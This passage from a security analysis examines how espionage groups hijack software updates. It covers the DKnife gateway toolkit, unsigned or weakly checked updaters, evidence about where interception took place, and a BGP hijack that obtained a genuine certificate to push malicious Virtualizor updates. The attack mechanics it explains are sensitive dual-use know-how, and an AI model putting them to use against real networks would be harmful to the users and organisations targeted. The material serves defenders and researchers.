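2. DKnife replies with a manifest prepared for that app. Talos found 185 of these files, mostly for popular Chinese services.
3. The link in the manifest leads to a private address that DKnife has created on the victim's local network.
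4. A DKnife component answers at that address, and the phone downloads a malicious app stored on the gateway.

The phone doesn't contact the attackers' server for the download because DKnife has already fetched the malicious app. DKnife downloads the app over plain HTTP and checks it against a hash from a list that arrived over the same unencrypted connection, a weakness shared by many of the updaters the attackers exploit.

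DKnife can also redirect requests for Windows programs. It compares web requests with its rules and, when a request for a program or an archive matches, sends the computer to another file. The rules can limit how often DKnife tries to infect the same victim and for how long. Talos recovered a Windows file that installs DarkNimbus and ShadowPad, another backdoor used by Chinese groups. Talos didn't obtain the rules, so it couldn't determine which Windows downloads the attackers had chosen.

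DKnife can also give false DNS answers, so attackers can use both methods from one device. It can read a list of targets identified by their equipment's hardware address or their broadband login.

Some of DKnife's other functions help the attackers after they have infected a device. It sends forged packets to close connections from 360 Total Security and Tencent's PC management software. It also tries to read passwords from encrypted email connections by presenting its own certificate. No recognised authority issued this certificate, so a mail program that checks certificates properly should reject it. Talos suggested that malware on the victim's device might make the device accept the certificate, but had no files that could confirm this.

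DarkNimbus, like NSPX30, sends requests to legitimate addresses for the interceptor to answer. The Android version requests a page on Baidu's translation site that Baidu does not answer. The Windows version contacts 1.1.1.1, a public DNS resolver run by the American company Cloudflare. In both cases, DKnife replies with the address of the attackers' command server. This hides less than NSPX30's method, because DarkNimbus then contacts that address, which a defender may see in the traffic.

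Researchers had guessed from DarkNimbus's unusual way of communicating that it worked with an interceptor, and the discovery of DKnife confirmed this. ESET and Kaspersky had used similar reasoning about NSPX30 and WinDealer, so the discovery also makes their conclusions more credible. But Talos reported no link between DKnife and either Blackwood or LuoYu, and the tools those two groups use on the network remain unknown.

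Talos linked DKnife to TheWizards because a server configured like DKnife's also hosted WizardNet, that group's backdoor, and the download addresses followed the same pattern. Talos concluded that the tools shared developers or operators. ESET (2025) had linked TheWizards to a Chinese company, Dianke Network Security Technology, and the word "dianke" appears several times in DKnife's code. The shared name suggests a connection to the company but doesn't prove that the company made DKnife.

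## What the updaters failed to check

An attacker who intercepts an update request can get malware onto the computer only if the updater accepts the attacker's reply. The updaters in these attacks either checked nothing or checked things that an attacker could supply as easily as the software's maker could.

### Tencent's QQUrlMgr

QQUrlMgr is the program that updates Tencent QQ on Windows. From November 2020 it downloaded installers for Evasive Panda's backdoor, MgBot, from a Tencent domain. ESET (2023) examined its code and found that an update has four steps:

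1. QQUrlMgr requests the update manifest from a fixed address over plain HTTP.
2. The server returns an encrypted manifest, which QQUrlMgr decrypts with a 128-bit key. The key is part of the program, so every copy contains the same one.
3. QQUrlMgr downloads the file named in the manifest, again over plain HTTP.
4. It computes the file's MD5 hash and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If the two match, it runs the file.

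QQUrlMgr therefore uses both encryption and a hash, but neither would stop an attacker who has a copy of QQ.

A toy hash shows why checking a file against the hash in its manifest doesn't stop an attacker who can change both. Suppose an update consists of the digits 2718, and the manifest lists their sum, 18, as the hash. If a bad connection turns the file into 2713, the sum is 13 and the updater rejects it. But an attacker can replace the file with 9950 and the hash in the manifest with 23. The updater also gets 23, so it runs the file. With a real hash function, it is extremely hard to make a second file that matches a given hash, but an attacker who writes the manifest doesn't have to. MD5 is old and weak, but a stronger hash function would have failed in the same way.

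Encrypting the manifest protects the hash only if the attacker doesn't have the key. Suppose the key is a rule to move each letter three places along the alphabet. Tencent's server would send "update" as "xsgdwh". An attacker who has found the rule in their own copy of the program can send "attack" as "dwwdfn", and the updater will decrypt that too. QQ's cipher is far stronger, but only against people who don't have the key. A shared key can show who wrote a message if only two parties have it, but anyone who installs QQ can extract this one. Signatures avoid the problem because the key inside the program can check them but not create them.

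ESET worked from the code and never obtained a manifest, genuine or forged. It thought the hash check supported the theory that attackers had broken into Tencent's update server, since they had to supply a matching hash. But attackers intercepting the traffic could also have supplied one if they had the built-in key, and ESET acknowledged that they might have known it. The hash check therefore does little to show whether the attackers broke into the server or intercepted the updates.

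*WUP! There It Is* (2016), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed in practice that a built-in key allows forgery. It examined another Tencent product, QQ Browser. The Android version decrypted the server's replies with a built-in key, so the researchers could forge a reply that offered the game Angry Birds as an update. Android doesn't let an app signed with a different key replace an installed one, so the phone showed a prompt to install a new app. A real attacker could have given that app QQ Browser's name and icon.

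Tencent then switched to a new key for each session, but the phone generated that key from the current time. In *When Textbook RSA is Used to Protect the Privacy of Hundreds of Millions of Users*, Knockel, Ristenpart and Crandall (2018) found the right key in fewer than 70,000 guesses. An attacker beside the path would have to finish guessing before the real reply arrived.

### Connections without encryption or identity checks

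The simplest fault is to download programs over plain HTTP and run them without checks. Some updaters do this even though they fetch the manifest over HTTPS. In January 2026 a security researcher found this fault in the updater for several optional tools from the chipmaker AMD. MrBruh's *The RCE that AMD wouldn’t fix* describes a manifest that arrived securely but contained HTTP links to the programs. The updater ran the downloads without checking for a signature. AMD (2026) confirmed the flaw and listed fixed versions of three tools.

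Older software from IObit had the problem one step earlier. According to a 2022 entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public database of software flaws, five programs sold under the IObit and iTop names fetched a configuration file over HTTP, read the update's location from it and tried to install the update with administrator rights. Evasive Panda's fake updater for IObit Smart Defrag, which Kaspersky couldn't trace to its source, may have exploited a similar weakness, but this is only a guess because Smart Defrag isn't among the five programs.

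An updater can also use HTTPS without properly checking the server's identity. GoSign Desktop, an Italian program for signing documents, stopped checking certificates when a user configured a proxy, a server that relays web traffic and is common in offices. An attacker on the network could then present a home-made certificate and supply a forged manifest. The manifest contained a SHA-256 hash, which is much stronger than MD5, but no signature. Fiorillo, Ongaro and Lunardi (2025) showed in *Multiple Vulnerabilities in GoSign Desktop leads to Remote Code Execution* that an attacker could therefore replace both the package and its hash. On Linux the malicious package would run with full administrator rights.

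Another document-signing program, eParakstītājs 3.0 for Windows, accepted any certificate. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0392* (2026) adds that the program checked for updates at every launch and verified neither a signature nor a checksum on the installer. Version 1.10.0 fixed the flaw. SumatraPDF, a document reader, required a valid certificate in versions 3.5.0 to 3.5.2 but didn't check that it belonged to the right domain, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-25961*. An attacker could therefore use a free certificate for a domain of their own.

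### Missing signatures

Even correct certificate checks don't help if the maker no longer owns the domain name. Sogou Zhuyin, a typing program for traditional Chinese, shut down in 2019, and its update domain later lapsed. CyCraft's *TAOTH Analysis* (2025) reports that attackers registered the domain in October 2024 and began serving malicious updates the next month. They infected at least several hundred victims without intercepting any traffic. As the domain's new owners, they could have obtained a valid certificate for it. The old program could have blocked the malicious updates only by requiring every update to carry the maker's signature.

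GoSign's makers added this protection in November 2025. Version 2.4.1 verifies a signature on the manifest, which stops the forged updates even though the program still doesn't check certificates when it uses a proxy. An interceptor could still steal login tokens from those connections.

### Signatures that prove too little

Windows programs usually carry a signature in Microsoft's Authenticode format. According to Microsoft's specification, quoted by Openwall (2026), the signature identifies the publisher and shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. Microsoft's *Vulnerabilities in Web Applications due to improper use of Crypto* tells developers to check both that the signature is valid and that the certificate belongs to their own organisation.

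Fiddler, a tool for inspecting web traffic, made only the first check when it loaded additional code libraries. As Eric (2025) explains in *Runtime Signature Checking Threat Model*, it silently accepted a signature from anyone with a certificate from a recognised authority. This flaw didn't concern updates, and an attacker who could plant a library could also have switched the check off. The same flaw would be more serious in an updater, because it would let in malware such as BlackTech's Plead, which was signed with a stolen certificate.

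Even an updater that checks for the right publisher can still fail. Many desktop programs use a ready-made component called electron-updater. Doyensec's *Signature Validation Bypass Leading to RCE In Electron-Updater* (2020) found that if the signature check stopped with an error, the component installed the update anyway. An attacker could cause such an error through the name of the update file. A later flaw allowed electron-updater to verify one file and install another. According to Miggo's *CVE-2024-39698*, the developers fixed it by making the component confirm that the two files were the same. Sparkle, which updates many Mac programs, also allowed an attacker to replace a signed update with a different one before version 2.6.4, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-0509* (2025).

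### Signed installers and unsigned instructions

The Windows version of QQ Browser did check that Tencent had signed the installer. But the manifest was unsigned and came over plain HTTP, and Citizen Lab found two ways to exploit this.

The first attack used the file name in the manifest. The browser saved the downloaded file under that name before checking the file's signature, so by adding a folder path to the name, the researchers could overwrite the browser itself with a program of their choice. Windows would then start that program the next time the user opened QQ Browser.

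The second used an earlier QQ Browser installer that Tencent had signed and that downloaded its files without checking their signatures. When the researchers offered this installer as the update, QQ Browser recognised Tencent's signature and ran it. The installer then downloaded the researchers' own program. The user had to click through the old installer, but few people would find that odd after checking for updates.

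A more careful updater would have checked that the signed file was QQ Browser and that it was newer than the installed version. Knockel and colleagues point out that Android refuses to replace an installed app with an older version. Windows leaves that check to each program's maker.

ASUS made a similar mistake nine years later in DriverHub, a preinstalled program that downloads drivers. MrBruh found in *One-Click RCE in ASUS’s Preinstalled Driver Software* that DriverHub would run with administrator rights any program signed by ASUS. One such program, an ASUS installer, read a plain text file beside it that specified what to run next. Candid.Technology explains that attackers could supply the unmodified installer with their own text file. The signature remained valid because it covered only the installer. An attacker would have used this flaw through a malicious website, without intercepting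 traffic, but an updater that fetched both files over HTTP would be open to the same attack.

### How common the faults are

Published research gives only indirect figures. In late September 2026, GCVE's *CWE-494* listed 364 published flaws in which software downloaded code and ran it without sufficient checks. The list covers all kinds of software and doesn't show how many updaters are sound, but it does show that the fault is still being reported. Notepad++, a text editor, and Veeam's corporate backup software both had updater flaws that someone intercepting traffic could exploit, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-15556* (2026) and The Hacker News.

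*Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices* (2022) studied recorded traffic from internet-connected household devices and found that some didn't protect their firmware updates at all. It also found that 60% of devices supported weak forms of encryption and that an attacker could make 10% use an older, weaker version of the protocol. Both figures describe the devices' connections in general, not their updates specifically.

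Research on Chinese software mostly measures how well programs protect their users' data. In 2015 and 2016, Citizen Lab examined three popular Chinese browsers, UC Browser, Baidu Browser and QQ Browser, and found similar weaknesses in all of them. Baidu Browser and QQ Browser used the same unusual variant of a cipher, which the researchers thought was very unlikely to be a coincidence. They suggested that industry habits, government pressure or both might explain the similarities, but had no explicit evidence that the government had ordered the design. They also noted a more ordinary cause of insecure updates, which was that Android developers in China had to build their own updaters because Google's app store wasn't available there.

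Typing programs matter because several espionage groups have exploited the one made by Sogou. In August 2023, Citizen Lab's *Please Do Not Make It Public* put Sogou's monthly users at more than 455 million, about 70% of people who use Chinese typing software. The program sends some of what people type to Sogou's servers for suggestions, and the researchers found that someone on the network could break its home-made encryption and read the text. A follow-up study in April 2024, summarised in Citizen Lab's *敲敲打打*, tested keyboard apps from nine vendors and found that an eavesdropper could read everything typed in eight of them. The researchers estimated that up to one billion people were at risk.

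Those results concern keystrokes, which an app can leak even if its updater is secure. Sogou had flaws in both. EFF, an American digital rights group, listed version 13.7 as the Windows release that fixed the keystroke flaw, but Sogou still used plain HTTP for an update check in 2026, when SlippyNunchucks exploited it. Tencent had fixed the connection that Citizen Lab reported but had not secured all the program's other connections.

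Developers who buy a ready-made updater can get an insecure one. Advanced Installer, a commercial tool for building installers and updaters, can require that an update be signed with the same certificate as the updater. Cyderes, a security company, found that this option is off by default and that the tool's own makers didn't use it for their updates. *How to Avoid Software Update Security Vulnerabilities with Advanced Installer* (Ivanescu, February 2026) told customers that the danger is easy to avoid if they configure updates properly. That is true, but developers who keep the default settings don't get the signature check.

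### What vendors did when told

Some vendors fixed their updaters within weeks. Citizen Lab reported the QQ Browser flaws to Tencent on 5 February 2016. Tencent announced fixed versions on 8 March, but the researchers could find no change in the Windows version and asked about it. By 14 March Tencent had moved the Windows update check to HTTPS, which stopped an interceptor from using either attack. ASUS took a month to patch DriverHub in spring 2025.

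InfoCert, GoSign's maker, also needed about a month. It confirmed in a call on 16 October 2025 that the flaw affected more than a million users, and agreed to a deadline of 31 October. It then stopped answering the researchers. It released the fix on 4 November without announcing it, so users had no particular reason to install that version quickly.

AMD took much longer. It closed MrBruh's report on 6 February 2026, the day it arrived, because its reward programme excluded attacks that depend on interception. It reopened the case a day later, after MrBruh's article attracted wide attention online. Fixed versions of the three tools came out between March and late May, and AMD published its notice on 9 June. MrBruh got credit but no payment, and estimated that the flaw would have earned about $10,000 if the programme had covered it. Rules like these give researchers little reason to look for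 the flaws that the espionage groups exploit.

AMD told MrBruh that the new updater uses HTTPS and verifies signatures. MrBruh confirmed that it uses HTTPS but found only a CRC-32 check on the downloaded file. CRC-32 is a short checksum for catching transmission errors, and an attacker can easily make a malicious file that matches it. HTTPS now protects users from an ordinary interceptor, but the checksum wouldn't protect them if someone broke into AMD's update server.

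Baidu, Vivo and Xiaomi didn't reply to Citizen Lab about the 2024 keyboard study, according to The Register, although Baidu fixed the most serious flaws. Honor's phones had no way to update the keyboard app.

A fix for an insecure updater usually has to arrive through that same updater, so an interceptor can block the fix or replace it with malware. AMD's customers had a further problem, because the old updater crashed when the server redirected it to the manifest's new address. The crash probably made the flaw impossible to exploit, MrBruh noted, but it also kept the updater from installing its own fix. MrBruh advised users to remove AMD's software and download it again from the company's website.

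## Where the interception happened: provider, router or update server

An updater with the flaws described above accepts a forged reply from anyone who can deliver one, so the flaws alone don't show where the attacker was. Victims need to know this because the fix depends on it. Replacing an office router won't stop an attacker at the provider, and even securing the whole route won't help if the malware comes from the software maker's own server.

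### ESET's two explanations for the QQ infections

ESET discovered Evasive Panda's hijacked QQ updates in January 2022 and traced the infections back to 2020. The victims were in the Chinese provinces of Gansu, Guangdong and Jiangsu, except for one in Nigeria. Most of the Chinese victims belonged to a single international NGO that worked in two of those provinces.

The victims' computers had downloaded MgBot from IP addresses that historical DNS records linked to Tencent's domain, so ESET believed the addresses were genuine. That meant attackers had either broken into Tencent's update servers or intercepted the traffic.

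Attackers on the update servers would have needed a way to single out a few QQ users, because other users received legitimate updates through the same channel. ESET had seen this kind of selection before at BigNox, a Hong Kong software company. Of the more than 100,000 BigNox users in ESET's data, only five received malware through an update. ESET suspected that the attackers had altered the part of the server that answers update requests. The five targets got a link to the attackers' server, and everyone else got the usual link.

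The BigNox attack shows that a tiny number of victims doesn't rule out a compromised update server. It is a poorer match for the QQ downloads, because QQ's updater fetched MgBot from what looked like Tencent's own servers, so attackers using the BigNox method would also have had to put their file there. ESET asked Tencent whether the full web address was legitimate, but Tencent couldn't confirm it.

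The evidence for interception came from the IP addresses of the Chinese victims, which were in China Telecom's ranges when they received MgBot. Researchers had already suspected interception on that company's network because LuoYu's WinDealer contacts random addresses there. ESET called the overlap a small coincidence.

It may be even less than that, because China Telecom is one of China's largest providers and members of one NGO often share an office connection. Suppose 40% of internet users in the area were its customers. The chance that six unrelated victims all used China Telecom would be 0.4<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.4%. If the six worked in two offices, the chance would be 0.4<sup>2</sup>, or 16%.

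WinDealer's random addresses don't prove that LuoYu was inside China Telecom either. An attacker on the victim's router would see all of WinDealer's packets, whatever their destination. For Evasive Panda, ESET considered both a compromised router or gateway and access to a provider's backbone "through legal or illegal means". It could neither prove nor rule out either of its two main explanations.

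### The provider in Volexity's investigation

Volexity had much better evidence of where the interception happened in the Evasive Panda attack it investigated in 2023, because the false DNS answers stopped immediately when the victim's internet provider restarted some equipment and took other parts offline. This timing strongly suggests that the interception happened in the provider's network. False answers from elsewhere on the internet should have resumed once the connection was back. The attackers could have noticed the investigation and stopped at that moment, though this would be quite a coincidence. Investigators never identified the compromised device.

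Accounts differ on what the attackers controlled. Volexity's report refers to the provider's "DNS infrastructure", and TechRepublic described a compromised DNS server. But Steven Adair, Volexity's chief executive, said "this was not the hack of the ISP's DNS servers", according to TechSpot. He said the attackers had compromised equipment that carried internet traffic.

TechSpot also reported that the attackers altered queries to the public resolvers run by Google and Cloudflare, which supports Adair's account. These queries cross the provider's network but don't go to its resolver, so an attacker who controlled only the resolver couldn't have changed the answers.

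Adair told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the idea behind the attack isn't that hard, but using it successfully is "more top-tier". Volexity didn't name the provider. Its researcher Paul Rascagneres told TechRepublic that the company didn't know whether Evasive Panda had compromised other providers, which is difficult to determine from outside.

### Whether the 2023 case explains the earlier infections

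Volexity wrote that its case "confirms the supposition made by ESET" about how MgBot infected computers, and that ESET had proposed interception as the most likely explanation. ESET had declined to choose between explanations. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers compromised an ISP to deliver malicious software updates* described ESET's unanswered question and then Volexity's finding, so a reader could easily take the finding as the answer.

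In 2023, false DNS answers sent victims to the attackers' server in Hong Kong. In 2020 and 2021, however, victims' computers downloaded MgBot from addresses that seem to have been Tencent's. If a false DNS answer had redirected those downloads, ESET would have recorded an address belonging to the attackers.

ESET never obtained a manifest, so it is possible that the attackers used a false DNS answer for the manifest alone. But that would only have determined which file QQ fetched. Someone would still have had to put MgBot on Tencent's server or insert it into the traffic on the way.

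If interception explains the QQ infections, the attackers must therefore have tampered with the web traffic itself. This is plausible because CATCHDNS can forge web replies as well as DNS answers, and LuoYu and Blackwood appear to have delivered malware from genuine addresses in this way. Volexity's case also shows that Evasive Panda could intercept traffic at a provider by 2023. Interception is now the more likely explanation, but Volexity's case doesn't prove it or show that the attackers were intercepting traffic at a provider in 2020.

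ThaiCERT (2025), Thailand's computer emergency response team, was also more certain than its source when it summarised Kaspersky's research on the group's later attacks, from 2022 to 2024. It listed Tencent's update servers among the domains for which the attackers had falsified DNS answers, but Kaspersky never established how the fake QQ updaters reached the victims.

### Blackwood's victims outside China

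ESET could say more about where Blackwood intercepted traffic because NSPX30 implants in Japan and the United Kingdom had received their backdoor in reply to requests meant for Baidu. The victim in the United Kingdom was a Chinese speaker connected to the network of a well-known public research university.

Some of Baidu's addresses appear to use anycast, in which servers in different parts of the world share one address. The network delivers each request to one of them, usually a nearby one. A request from London might therefore reach a server in Europe without entering China, and an attacker at a Chinese provider would not see it. ESET concluded that the interceptor was probably closer to the victims than to Baidu's network, and unlikely to be at a Chinese provider.

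The argument is reasonable but has gaps. ESET illustrated anycast with the block of addresses to which NSPX30 sends stolen data, but it had only assumed that the attackers intercepted this data. The deliveries ESET saw went through Baidu's main website. For those, the argument relies on the more general point that Baidu has some servers abroad, so foreign victims' traffic may not pass through China.

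Blackwood also had victims in China, including a large manufacturer and a Japanese company's office. Their traffic would normally pass through Chinese providers, so Blackwood could have intercepted it there while using other interception points abroad.

An interceptor near a victim could be on a home router, a university gateway or a local provider's network. ESET favoured routers or gateways, partly because researchers had recently found router implants linked to another Chinese group, Mustang Panda. An attacker would also probably find it easier to compromise a router in each of three countries than a provider in each.

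Precise timings of the traffic could have narrowed down the interceptor's location, but ESET published none. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a forged reply arrived two milliseconds after the request, the two could have travelled at most 400 kilometres in total, so the interceptor was no more than 200 kilometres away. A slow reply would do much less to narrow down the location, because the interceptor's equipment could have caused the delay.

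### Routers in the BlackTech case

ESET captured one of the altered manifests in the 2019 attacks on ASUS WebStorage users in Taiwan, but had to infer where the attackers had changed it. It considered the affected organisations' routers the most probable place, because most of them came from the same manufacturer and had administration pages that anyone on the internet could reach. The security company Trend Micro had reported that BlackTech broke into vulnerable routers and used some as command servers.

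ESET couldn't fully exclude a compromise of ASUS's servers but thought it less likely, partly because legitimate updates arrived through the same mechanism and because the attackers used a separate malicious program instead of hiding their code in ASUS's software. The first reason is weak, because the BigNox attackers also left most users' updates alone.

The shared make of router would be better evidence that the routers were involved if ESET had said how common that make was in Taiwan. If 60% of similar organisations used it, most victims would probably have it even if the routers weren't involved in the attack. ESET didn't report examining a router or finding malware on one.

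Four years later, in its report on the QQ infections, ESET wrote that it had discovered BlackTech intercepting traffic "through compromised ASUS routers". In its 2019 report, ESET had called router compromise only the most probable explanation and hadn't named the manufacturer. ESET may have learned more by then, but it published no new evidence with the firmer statement.

### An infected computer posing as a router

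The evidence about TheWizards is much stronger because ESET recovered one of the group's interception tools. The tool, Spellbinder, runs on an ordinary Windows computer that the attackers have already infected by some other means. It hijacks the updates of other computers on the same local network:

1. Spellbinder announces five times a second that the infected computer is a router for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system.
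2. Windows computers with IPv6 switched on accept the announcement automatically and start sending their IPv6 traffic to the infected computer.
3. When one of them looks up a domain on Spellbinder's list, Spellbinder answers with the address of the hijacking node. The list includes many domains linked to Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and other Chinese companies.
4. The program that made the query contacts the hijacking node and receives a malicious update.

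Engineers were discussing this weakness as early as 2008. It persists because many networks run mainly on the older IPv4 system, and their administrators overlook the IPv6 support built into their computers.

ESET first analysed Spellbinder in 2022 and saw attackers deploy a newer version in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 version contained the address of the server that sent malicious updates to QQ that year. This links the tool, the attackers' position in the network and the hijacked update more directly than the evidence in any of the cases above.

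Spellbinder configures computers to use two addresses from China Telecom's backbone as their DNS servers. ESET found no evidence that either address belonged to a legitimate DNS server, and neither seemed to answer queries from the internet. An investigator who found these addresses in a victim's settings might suspect the provider, although the false answers came from another computer in the same office.

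TheWizards may also have intercepted updates from other positions in the network. Cisco Talos linked the group to DKnife, a toolkit for gateways, so some hijacked updates attributed to TheWizards may not have involved Spellbinder.

PlushDaemon's EdgeStepper was built for routers, so it is also good evidence of interception there, though ESET's sample didn't come from a victim's router.

### Russian attacks on routers and providers

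Russian groups have used the same positions, and some of their operations are better documented. In April 2026 Microsoft reported that Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, had been changing the DNS settings of poorly secured home and small-office routers since at least August 2025. This sent computers' DNS queries to the attackers' resolvers. Microsoft identified more than 200 affected organisations and 5,000 consumer devices.

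The attackers' resolvers usually returned correct answers while the group collected the queries. They returned false answers only to selected targets. Some false answers led to a server that imitated Outlook on the web, Microsoft's email site. The server had no valid TLS certificate, so the attackers could read the traffic only if the victim ignored the browser's warning. The group also intercepted connections to servers of at least three government organisations in Africa.

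Microsoft saw Forest Blizzard collect information but not deliver malware, though it noted that the same position would allow the group to do so. The campaign shows that an attacker with access to thousands of routers may interfere with only a few targets. The small number of victims in the Chinese cases is therefore weak evidence of how many networks the attackers could reach.

In 2025 Microsoft reported that Secret Blizzard, a Russian state group also known as Turla, had also intercepted traffic at internet providers, in this case in Moscow, to infect computers at foreign embassies. Microsoft thought Russia's lawful interception system had probably helped. If so, the group might not have needed to hack a provider. ESET's phrase "legal or illegal means" allows for the same possibility in China, but ESET had no evidence of how Evasive Panda might have gained such access.

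ESET had already listed an earlier Turla operation among cases where attackers delivered malware by intercepting traffic at internet providers. Its other examples were StrongPity2 and FinFisher, a commercial spyware product.

### How AOMEI mistook a server compromise for interception

*Google uncovers brief AOMEI supply chain malware attack* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how attackers altered a configuration file so that AOMEI's program fetched malware from an outside server. A customer's records would show a connection to AOMEI followed by a download from somewhere else. AOMEI reportedly blamed interception at first, and forging the manifest in transit might have left similar records.

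Other details pointed to AOMEI's servers. Santharam and colleagues found that the program fetched its configuration files over HTTPS, so an interceptor would have needed a fraudulent certificate or a flaw in the program's certificate check. ManageEngine had also detected the attack on 28 May at two organisations in different countries that shared no infrastructure, administrators or suppliers. An interceptor would have needed access to both networks and had to attack them at nearly the same time. One altered file on AOMEI's server is a much simpler explanation for both infections.

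The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists three periods of tampering that investigators confirmed: ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July. A computer that checked for updates once a day at a random time would have had about a 1.5% chance of checking during one of them (21 minutes out of 1,440), yet there were victims in 11 countries.

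AOMEI investigated after ManageEngine's first warning in June and fixed some possible weaknesses, but couldn't find the cause. It told Martin and Greig that it found traces of the intrusion in its server logs only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of the tampering in July. The attackers had struck at least twice more since the first warning. Nobody has established who they are or where they are based.

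Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) called this the first supply-chain compromise its investigators had seen with such short periods of tampering. Such brief tampering weakens two common arguments for interception. A maker that finds nothing wrong with its servers may have looked at the wrong time, so the lack of known malicious files on ASUS's servers in 2019 is only modest evidence of interception. There may also be few victims because the attackers altered the server only briefly, not because they intercepted updates on the network.

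Most of the Chinese victims of the QQ infections belonged to one NGO. Brief tampering alone would have infected whoever happened to check for updates, so someone must have selected the victims, either on the server or by intercepting their traffic. Tencent's server logs from the exact times of the infections might have shown which.

### Links to other telecom intrusions

Volexity's case is a clear example of a Chinese group breaking into a telecom company and hijacking updates from there. Reports on two other intrusions suggest similar access but don't connect it to updates.

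In April 2023 the security company Symantec reported that Evasive Panda had targeted a telecom company in Africa. ESET mentioned this right after explaining how the group could use a provider's backbone to answer update requests, but didn't suggest that the group had intercepted traffic at the African company.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2024 that Lumen, an American network company, had found malware on internet providers' routers that could intercept customers' passwords. Lumen believed that Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, was using it. The newspaper described Volexity's case as the work of a different group at a different provider. An attacker who can intercept passwords on a provider's router might also be able to alter an unencrypted update, but the newspaper did not mention any hijacked updates.

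### The evidence case by case

The ratings concern only where the attackers were, not whether the attacks took place.

| Case | Suspected position | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackTech, ASUS WebStorage, 2019 | Victims' routers | Same make of router at most victims, with administration pages open to the internet | Moderate |
| Evasive Panda, Tencent QQ, 2020–2021 | Tencent's servers or a point on the route | Downloads from apparently genuine addresses; most Chinese victims in one NGO | Low; interception more likely |
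| Evasive Panda, Volexity's case, 2023 | Internet provider | False DNS answers stopped when the provider restarted equipment | High for the provider; exact device unknown |
| Evasive Panda, Kaspersky's cases, 2022–2024 | Providers or victims' routers | False addresses varied with the victim's location and provider | Low for either |
| LuoYu, WinDealer | Unknown point on the route | Malware contacts random addresses that the attackers are unlikely to control | Low |
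| Blackwood, NSPX30 | Near the victims, perhaps on routers | Interception worked in Japan and the UK; Baidu has servers outside China | Moderate for a nearby position abroad; low for routers |
| TheWizards, Spellbinder, 2022–2024 | Infected computer on the victim's local network | Recovered tool contains the hijacking node's address | High |
| PlushDaemon, EdgeStepper | Victims' routers | Recovered implant built for such devices, though not taken from a victim's router | Fairly high |
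| Unknown attackers, AOMEI, 2026 | Maker's update servers | AOMEI's server logs; near-simultaneous infections at unrelated organisations | Very high |

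## How a route hijack defeats HTTPS

HTTPS normally stops an interceptor because the interceptor has no valid TLS certificate for the software maker's domain. But certificate authorities usually check who controls a domain with an automatic test over the internet. An attacker who can divert that test too can obtain a genuine certificate and pose as the update server without triggering a warning.

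In August 2026 someone did this to the updates of Virtualizor, a program that hosting companies use to manage the virtual servers they rent to customers. Nobody has identified the attacker. Softaculous, which makes Virtualizor, didn't attribute the attack, according to Risky Bulletin's *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates* (2026), and the published analyses don't link it to China or any of the China-aligned groups.

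### How a false route beats the real one

The internet's tens of thousands of separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. BGP itself doesn't check whether an announcement is true. In a BGP hijack, a network announces addresses that belong to someone else and attracts the traffic meant for those addresses.

When two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one for the smaller block, which engineers call "more specific", even if that route is longer. Similarly, a postal service with one rule for mail to Munich and another for a single street there would use the street's rule for a letter to that street.

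Softaculous kept its update server at Hetzner, a German hosting company, which announced the server's address as part of a block of 65,536 addresses. At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, a false announcement appeared for 256 of those addresses, including the update server and Softaculous's billing site. Nobody else was announcing this smaller block, so every network that accepted the false route used it instead of Hetzner's.

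The route led to NexonHost, a Romanian hosting company, through Zet.net, a transit provider that connects smaller networks to the rest of the internet, but this doesn't show who sent the announcement. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, an analysis for the network monitoring company Kentik, suggested that someone had broken into NexonHost or that a customer had exploited weak security there. According to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026), NexonHost's operator could also have acted deliberately. Neither NexonHost nor Zet.net had published a statement when Ipregistry published its account.

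### Passing the route-origin check

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) gives network operators a partial defence against false routes. The holder of an address block publishes a signed authorisation that names the network where routes to the block may start, called the origin, and the smallest block that this network may announce. Other networks can compare each announcement with the authorisation and reject it if it doesn't match.

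An announcement includes a list of the networks along the route, ending with the origin. The attacker put Hetzner at the end of the list, although Hetzner hadn't sent the announcement. The check only confirms that the named origin has permission to announce the block, so the forged announcement passed.

The false route's block size also passed the RPKI check, because Hetzner had authorised blocks as small as 256 addresses even though it announced only the large block. Networks that used RPKI to reject false routes therefore accepted this one as valid. Everywan (2026) found the same loose authorisation in records going back to March 2021.

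If Hetzner had authorised only the large block, the attacker would have had to forge an announcement for all of it to pass the check. Routers would then have had two routes to the same block, and they generally prefer the shorter one. They usually don't choose the forged route because the added origin makes it longer, as APNIC's *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022) explained.

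### Diverting the certificate test

The attacker still needed a certificate, because Virtualizor's updater used HTTPS. They got one from Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues certificates automatically:

1. The attacker requested a certificate for 26 names belonging to Softaculous, including the update server's.
2. Let's Encrypt tested whether the applicant controlled those names by contacting the servers behind them.
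3. The false route carried the test to the attacker's server, which gave the expected answer.
4. Let's Encrypt issued the certificate. It appeared in a public log of certificates at 21:30, 33 minutes after the false route.
5. Virtualizor installations that checked for updates on a diverted route then reached the attacker's server, accepted its certificate and downloaded a malicious package.

DNS gave the correct address throughout, and the certificate was genuine. The updater could still have rejected the package by checking for the maker's signature, but Softaculous hadn't added such a check.

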